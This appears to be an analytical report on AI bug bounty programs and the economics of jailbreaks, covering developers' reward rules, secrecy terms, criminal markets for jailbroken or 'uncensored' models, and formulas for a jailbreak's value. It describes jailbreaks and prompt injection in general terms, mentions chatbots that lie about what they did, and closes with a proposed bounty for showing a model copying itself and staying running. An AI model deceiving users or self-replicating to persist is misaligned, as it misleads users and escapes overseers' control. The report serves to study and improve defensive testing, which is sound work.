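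Google's AI bug bounty program pays a base reward of up to $20,000. The amount depends on the product as well as the flaw, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research tool with fewer users. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses can raise the total to $30,000 and that Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products over about two years. Before this program, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered $100 to $13,337 for abuse-related flaws and nothing for those Google already knew about.

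Google's $430,000 is the largest published total paid for flaws in AI systems, but it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's $55,000. Google's total covers many products over two years and excludes ordinary jailbreaks, while Anthropic's is for a single jailbreak challenge.

### A critique of OpenAI's public program

The forum post argues that all three companies' programs are too narrow, and it criticizes OpenAI's most sharply. It reported that, as of June 2026, OpenAI had rewarded only six flaws since the program began, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250. That was also the minimum payment, so OpenAI had apparently judged no flaw in those three months to be worth more.

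The post is the only source for these figures, and both may have changed since. It also says the program started in July 2025, but OpenAI announced the launch in March 2026. OpenAI announced its biology bounty for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so the post's date may be a mix-up between the two programs, or OpenAI may have run the safety program quietly before announcing it. Six rewards in eleven months is about one every two months, whereas six in the first three months of a new program would be two a month, which is a slow start but much less damning.

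Few rewards could mean that the products are hard to attack, that hardly anyone is trying, or that OpenAI rejects reports it ought to accept. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the products are hard to attack. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it has rejected or why, so outsiders can't rule out wrongful rejections. The post proposes that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons, leaving out dangerous details. This would also help researchers avoid spending time on flaws that won't earn a reward.

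The post's other main complaint is about OpenAI's reproducibility rule, which requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time, even though a flaw can do serious damage if it works only once. This is a strong objection for prompt injection because the attacker can aim the same text at many people. If an injection works 1% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, it will affect about 100 users but still fall far short of the threshold.

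OpenAI uses a stricter standard when it tests its own models against jailbreaks. In one test in the Astra system card, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time is serious by this standard, because it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The threshold makes reports much easier to check. If a flaw works half the time, someone who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work. If it works 1% of the time, they need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. That would be a lot of work for a person, but a program could often do it cheaply, so a lower threshold with automatic checking seems feasible.

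The post somewhat overstates the rule's scope. OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% figure only to prompt injection and data theft carried out through it. The program rules quoted in the post also allow less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the researcher can show that it was not a fluke. A rare but dangerous failure might therefore earn a reward, but the researcher has to do extra work to prove it without knowing whether OpenAI will accept the proof.

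The post criticized OpenAI's biology bounty for offering only $25,000 and running for only about three months, but a month later OpenAI doubled the reward and made the program permanent. Nothing suggests that the post caused the change. Its complaint about access still applies, since OpenAI still chooses who may take part. The post suggests letting newcomers show their skills in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, perhaps with a model grading their attempts. GitHub's split program already offers newcomers to software research a similar route into its better-paid tier.

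### Why developers choose the researchers and keep the results secret

Publishing a working biology jailbreak is dangerous, and this is the developers' main argument for secrecy. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it leaves out details of its safeguards that could help attackers. It has also written detailed scenarios of how someone might misuse the model to make a weapon, which it shares only with selected outside experts. The same reasoning applies to the biology bounty, because researchers in it see OpenAI's test questions and may learn how to get the model to answer them.

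Anthropic gave a more practical reason for starting with invited researchers in 2024. A small group would let it improve its procedures and reply to reports promptly with useful feedback. It planned to open the program more widely later. Its public challenge attracted hundreds of people, and in May 2025 it put up a form through which anyone could report a universal jailbreak, but its best-paid program remained restricted. According to the forum post, Anthropic promised to reply to successful submissions through the form within seven days but did not explicitly promise to pay for them.

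Developers have the strongest reason to vet researchers when the testing involves dangerous knowledge. They have less reason to do so for prompt injection, because a researcher can demonstrate the flaw by making an agent leak a fake password, and OpenAI and Google let the public report those flaws. The developers' rules on who may take part are therefore more consistent than they seem.

The secrecy terms seem broader than this argument requires. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a jailbreak could not publish the exchange, even with the dangerous parts removed. The public terms give no end date for the secrecy. A software embargo normally ends when the fix comes out. That rule would be hard to apply to jailbreaks, which may never be completely fixed, but a developer could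 still agree to release a summary after a year.

### Programs for the newest models

No developer appears to have announced a jailbreak bounty specifically for a model released since September 2026. In July, OpenAI described the biology bounty as covering its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, however, the program's public page still listed only GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may have added Astra without updating the page, since it promised to tell the program's researchers about changes in scope.

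The gap matters because Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes other ways of finding jailbreaks in the model. Staff and outside testers attack it, automated attackers search for new methods, and a team is on call around the clock to deal with new findings. OpenAI also retests earlier jailbreaks on each new version.

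This testing has produced measurable progress. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's own attackers generate many of the jailbreaks it tests against, and an outsider might try something different. OpenAI acknowledged this in the system card and included attackers it had not used in training. That is a better test, but it doesn't fully replace people who have their own ideas and a reason to look for flaws.

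The AI security company Gray Swan now sponsors some of that outside work. In October 2026 it relaunched its contest for attacking AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The total prize fund is six times OpenAI's top reward, but the winners will share it.

### Sharing reports between developers

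A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has no simple way to tell them all. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting process modeled on software security. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format so that developers could reproduce and rank them more easily. Developers would run broad disclosure programs and promise not to punish good-faith research. A shared system would send each report to all the developers and other organizations that the flaw might affect.

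Developers have made the most progress on ranking jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to score them, after concluding that the industry had no consistent method. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system but doesn't specify whether it is the same one.

Anthropic's draft covers cyber jailbreaks only. It scores each one on four things:

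- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0, whatever its other scores would have been.

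The first score can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have been serious because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0. A company that based its rewards on this scale would have to decide whether to use the score from the day of the report or the day it finishes its review.

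The fourth score, discoverability, is harder to use for setting bounties. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score 0, while one that is already public gets the maximum score. This makes sense for judging how urgent the danger is, but payments based on it would reward the easiest discoveries most. Anthropic has not attached any payments to the levels.

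A shared scale also does much less than the standard report that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It helps two companies agree on how bad a jailbreak is once both know about it, but it doesn't get the report from one to the other. The private bounties may even prevent that. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 appear to bar researchers bound by them from warning Anthropic that a prompt that jailbreaks GPT-5.5 also works on Claude. OpenAI could warn Anthropic itself, but the published terms don't commit it to doing so.

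Developers have only partly adopted the broader scope. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of harmful flaws that a security program would once have rejected, but it excludes jailbreaks. Legal protection is also incomplete. Researchers in a private program have the developer's permission to attack the model, but anyone else who does so may be violating the terms of use. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research may not cover a person who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot without breaking into anything.

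## How the analysis applies to jailbreaks and safety flaws

OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, while brokers have offered millions for a phone exploit. One likely reason for the gap is that a jailbreak is worth less to the person who keeps it, because it stops working sooner and most known buyers of jailbreaks can get something similar for free.

### What sets the price of a jailbreak

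| | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What a fix removes | Usually the flaw itself | Often only some forms of it |
| What else ends its use | Code changes, over years | A new model, often within months |
| Where else it works | Products that share the code | Sometimes other companies' models |
| Known buyers | Governments, brokers and criminals | Mostly low-level criminals |
| Automatic checking | Reliable for memory errors | Easy for refusals, hard for the quality of an answer |

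*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that any particular jailbreak works less well as developers update their models and filters, but that the underlying weakness remains. A jailbreak can therefore stop working as suddenly as a software exploit, yet blocking it hardly reduces the supply of others. That makes it difficult to charge much for any one jailbreak. A developer who pays for a jailbreak also gets less for the money than a software maker who pays for a flaw, unless the report reveals a general method that the developer can block.

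Open-weight models are an exception. Nobody can update a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a jailbreak for one never expires. These jailbreaks are still hard to sell, because people share them freely and the models are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

Some jailbreaks also work on models they were not designed for. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that the best attack succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that success depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models has more possible uses, and more people might find it, because anyone testing any of those models could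 come across it.

The difficulty of checking a jailbreak is the feature that varies most by subject. A program can easily tell whether a model refused a request, but judging whether the answer would help an attacker is harder, and in biology it may take an expert. Code is easier to test because a program can at least check whether it runs. Cheap automated search should therefore lower the cost of finding and confirming a cyber jailbreak more than a biology one.

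### The documented trade

Criminals sell access to AI models that answer forbidden requests, but prices are low, and much of what they sell doesn't involve a jailbreak.

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these services. The researchers identified 14 in underground markets in 2023, eight of which charged roughly $65 to $199 a month. They linked only three to jailbreak prompts and five to "uncensored" models, which produce any content without filtering. One well-known service took in over $28,000 in two months. But the researchers paid for it and never received access, and other customers reported the same, so part of the revenue probably came from fraud.

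Sellers of "hacker AI" were still exaggerating in 2026. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, which found such tools on sale for $60 to $700. The leaked code of one service contained an ordinary open model with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. The service mostly retold public articles. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Even if each had paid $700, the total would be $140,000, a little over half of what Google paid XBOW for one Chrome exploit chain.

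Some services resell a jailbroken mainstream model. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that researchers traced one openly advertised subscription to xAI's Grok. But such a seller depends on a developer who can block the jailbreak at any time. Markovic (2026) describes in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* a competing service that costs $35 to $75 a month and probably runs on an open model, which would let it keep working longer.

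Many criminals seem to want cheap access more than unrestricted answers. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, sellers offer access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%, at which a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a new login if the developer bans the first one.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They collected almost 98,000 discussions of AI on cybercrime forums and read several thousand. Forum users requested and shared jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. People who said they had built one much-publicized criminal chatbot admitted that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. In a further sample,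 running to July 2026, jailbreaks became more elaborate as developers improved their defenses.

Free alternatives limit what sellers can charge. *Dark LLMs* (2025) counted about 141,000 members in one public community for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 underground listings involving uncensored models, and in 12 of them users were sharing instructions for building a service rather than promoting one. A criminal who can use an open model should pay for a jailbreak only if the closed model can do something the open one can't, and open models soon catch up.

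None of these studies documents a government or an exploit broker buying a jailbreak. They mostly examined public forums and low-level criminals, though, so they would probably have missed such a sale.

Prompt injection could have a different market. It can give an attacker access to somebody else's data, which makes it more like a conventional exploit, so people who buy conventional exploits might want it too.

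### What a jailbreak loses when others can find it

The earlier formula for the value of a secret, v ÷ (r + m + h), also works for a jailbreak. Here m is mostly the rate at which new models replace old ones. If a replacement arrives every four months on average and the jailbreak never works on it, m is 3 per year. A jailbreak that brings in $1 million a year is then worth about $322,000 at the old rediscovery rate of 0.059, and $214,000 at the higher rate of 1.62. The jailbreak loses a third of its value, compared with 89% for the software exploit. The loss is smaller because a new model would probably have ended the jailbreak soon anyway.

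Four months is a reasonable guess, and may even be too long. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026. But a new release doesn't immediately remove the old model, and a jailbreak may carry over. The next table shows how much this matters:

| Chance that the jailbreak survives a new model | m | Value at h = 0.059 | Value at h = 1.62 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
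| None | 3 | $322,000 | $214,000 | 33% |
| Half | 1.5 | $622,000 | $315,000 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.3 | $2.44 million | $508,000 | 79% |

A jailbreak that also works on later models loses a larger share of its value when discovery gets cheaper, but it is still worth more than one that doesn't. Developers train new models to resist the jailbreaks they know about, so a jailbreak probably has a better chance of lasting if it stays secret. This gives the holder a reason not to disclose it, though a much weaker one once other people can find it cheaply.

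The formula also treats a model's replacement as random, but developers plan it. If the holder finds the jailbreak on the model's release day and developers replace the model exactly four months later, the fall is 22% instead of 33%.

The rediscovery rates are a bigger problem, because they come from software. So many people try jailbreaks for fun that the rediscovery rate for jailbreaks may have been high even before automated search. If it was already 1.62 and automation tripled it, a jailbreak that stops working when its model is retired would lose 41% of its value.

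Using a jailbreak on a closed model can also reveal it to the developer, since every conversation passes through the developer's servers. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the jailbreak in each conversation. If one person uses it once, there is a 99% chance that the developer won't notice, but if a seller's 200 customers each use it once, that chance falls to 13%. This may partly explain why jailbreaks on forums last only days, and a carefully guarded one could last longer.

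Stockpiling jailbreaks for a single later use was therefore a poor plan even at the old rate. Waiting a year would make sense only if using the jailbreak then were worth about 22 times as much as using it today. Selling to the developer looks better. At the old rate, an immediate $50,000 reward is worth more than keeping a jailbreak that brings in less than about $155,000 a year. At the new rate, that threshold rises to about $234,000. The 2023 service that took in $28,000 in two months earned the equivalent of $168,000 a year, which is above the old threshold but below the new one.

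That comparison is between a reward for biology jailbreaks and a business that advertised malware and phishing, so it gives only a sense of scale. It also leaves out the most dangerous user, someone trying to make a biological weapon, who won't sell a working jailbreak for $50,000 or any other sum a developer is likely to offer. The reward can help against that user only by getting an honest researcher to find the jailbreak first.

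### Rewards when a program can do the searching

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once many people have tools like this, several are likely to report nearly the same jailbreak.

A prize attracts more reports when the search costs less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Costs varied more than a hundredfold across the models, which suggests that jailbreaking the weakest cost less than about $140. In the simple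 race for one reward, a $50,000 prize would attract three or four reports at a search cost of $14,000, but more than 350 at $140.

Vetting limits how many people can send reports, however cheap searching becomes. A developer can also pay only for new methods, since a program can produce a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak. To test whether a second report is new, the developer could block the first jailbreak and then try the second. The second report is worth something only if its jailbreak still works, because otherwise the developer already had the fix. Under this rule, developers who make only narrow fixes have to keep paying for rewordings, which gives them a good incentive to fix the general problem.

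The developer can run the automated search before inviting outsiders, so that it pays them only for what its tools miss. Outsiders could also help direct those tools. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI is planning an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers, and a similar exercise could cover jailbreaks.

However, *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, which models a company that searches for flaws alongside bounty hunters, finds that policies to reduce duplicate reports can leave the company worse off. Under some conditions in the model, the company should lower its reward as more people take part.

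A more obvious drawback of vetting is that it shuts out people who search for fun. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* shows that even an unlimited crowd may fail to find a flaw unless some members can search at no cost or enjoy the work for its own sake. Jailbreaking attracts many such people, but a program that requires professional experience will turn most of them away.

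It will also miss harms that nobody thought to test for. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that ordinary users can discover flaws by accident, for example when a new kind of prompt injection hijacks their agent. A specialist working through a fixed set of biology questions is unlikely to notice that the same model encourages delusions. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) suggested a compromise for software, in which regular testers benefit from registering but anyone who happens to find a flaw can still claim the reward. For AI models, this would mean vetting people who work with dangerous knowledge and keeping a paid public channel for everything else.

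### What an unclaimed reward shows

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed using rewards to measure security. It defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. The maker offers a fixed reward for every distinct flaw and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would presumably report it, so if nobody does, the cost to break must be at least the reward. The encryption company RSA had already done something similar by offering up to $200,000 for breaking its keys.

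Current jailbreak reward programs don't meet Schechter's conditions, so an unclaimed reward isn't a reliable way to compare AI developers. He assumed that anyone with the skill could take part, but the developers with the largest rewards choose who may enter. If 20 approved researchers find nothing, this shows at most that the jailbreak was too expensive or too difficult for those 20.

Narrow scope causes a similar problem. Under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms, a prompt that got the model to answer four of the five biology questions could earn only a smaller, discretionary award, and a cyber jailbreak earned nothing. The full reward could therefore go unclaimed even if both kinds of jailbreak were cheap to find. Schechter also assumed that the maker had fixed every flaw it knew about, but a developer can rarely promise that for jailbreaks.

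An unclaimed reward is also weaker evidence of security if researchers doubt they will be paid. If a researcher with a valid jailbreak expects only a 50% chance of payment, because a rival might report it first or the developer might reject the report, then a $50,000 reward is worth $25,000 to that researcher. If no one claims it, the most that shows is that the cost to break is above $25,000. Wang and colleagues found that reports of flaws in Google's most sensitive services rose sharply after it raised its rewards in 2024, so the earlier lack of reports probably made those services look more secure than they were.

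Direct tests suggest that such a conclusion could be very wrong for AI models. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the UK institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Even ten hours of work at $150 an hour, however, costs only $1,500. The testers were experts, so other people might take much longer, but an unclaimed $25,000 reward would still have been poor evidence that nobody could jailbreak those models for less.

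Cheaper discovery can make an old result useless. Suppose a jailbreak costs $60,000 to find, so a $50,000 reward goes unclaimed for a year. A new tool then cuts the cost of finding it to $6,000, although neither the model nor the reward has changed. The year without a winner is almost no evidence of the new cost, and the developer has to wait while people search with the new tool. The UK institute announced its automated technique only two months after publishing the 40-fold improvement. Replacing the model also makes the old result less relevant, so a developer that does this every four months never has a long record for any one model.

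An unclaimed reward would be more informative if the developer published which model it covered, how many people tried, how long they spent and what tools they used. Both Schechter and Ozment wanted a trusted third party to help run such markets. In Ozment's version, it checks and ranks reports and holds the reward money, so the maker can't avoid paying by falsely calling a report a duplicate. This arrangement would suit jailbreaks well, because the third party could confirm results without publishing dangerous prompts.

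A claimed reward can be more informative than an unclaimed one. One team found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's filters when the company offered $20,000 for one. Breaking those filters therefore probably cost no more than about $20,000 at the time, unless the team was working mainly for fun.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest tracking what criminals charge for services that get around a model's safeguards. They had in mind services that make abusive images, one of which charged $1 a picture in 2023. A rising price could mean the safeguards are improving. Prices for hacking services would be harder to interpret, because many of those services are scams and because free open models hold prices down whatever the developers of closed models do.

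### Flaws that nobody would buy

Some flaws have no resale value. For example, a chatbot might lie to its users about what it has done, or confidently give them harmful medical advice. Hardly anyone would pay to be the only person who knows about this, so v in the formula is zero and the secret is worth nothing no matter how long it lasts. Developers can't use broker prices to decide what to pay for these flaws, because the finder's real alternatives to reporting them are to publish them or say nothing.

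The finder's costs are a better starting point. Anyone can take a screenshot of one bad answer, but showing that a model regularly deceives people may take days of repeated tests. At $150 an hour, 20 hours of work costs $3,000. The $250 average that OpenAI's public safety program was reportedly paying in mid-2026 would cover less than two hours. That may be enough for a user who noticed the problem by chance, but it is unlikely to persuade a specialist to investigate.

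The developer can also estimate how much harm an early report prevents. If H is the harm the flaw does each year, then:

value of a report = H ÷ (r + m + h)

If a flaw does $1 million of harm a year and disappears with the next model in about four months, a report of it is worth at most about $322,000 to the public at the old rediscovery rate. If the same flaw persists from one model to the next, that limit could be several million dollars. Both figures assume that the developer fixes the flaw promptly and that the next person to find it would also report it. The reward only needs to be large enough to get the work done.

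Cheap automated search may not raise h much for flaws like these. They have no resale market to attract searchers, and a program can't easily determine whether medical advice is harmful in a particular case or whether a false statement was deceptive. A report prevents more harm when nobody else is likely to report the same flaw soon. Developers may therefore have good reason to move some of their reward money from easily found jailbreaks to these flaws.

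When false answers are common, anyone can find one in minutes, and even a small payment would bring in a flood of reports. The forum post suggests paying for them only once they are so rare that a developer's own tests no longer find new ones. This also makes sense in the race model, because by then each new example would be expensive to find.

Developers could also pay more for a test that others can repeat than for a single example of a flaw. A good test for deception can still work after the original model is retired, so the developer can run it on each new release.

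Secrecy is harder to justify for these flaws than for biology jailbreaks. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who ask innocent questions, publishing the problem warns them and gives attackers little to use. A reward that requires a nondisclosure agreement could then amount to paying the finder to keep quiet. A short delay while the developer fixes the flaw may be reasonable, but a developer that wants these reports should let finders publish afterwards, especially since public credit may be most of what finders gain.

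The forum post suggests that organizations other than the developer could offer bounties for showing that a hypothetical danger is real, for example by getting a model to copy itself and keep running in a controlled environment. A developer might not want such a demonstration on record, but a government or a research charity would have good reason to pay for it.
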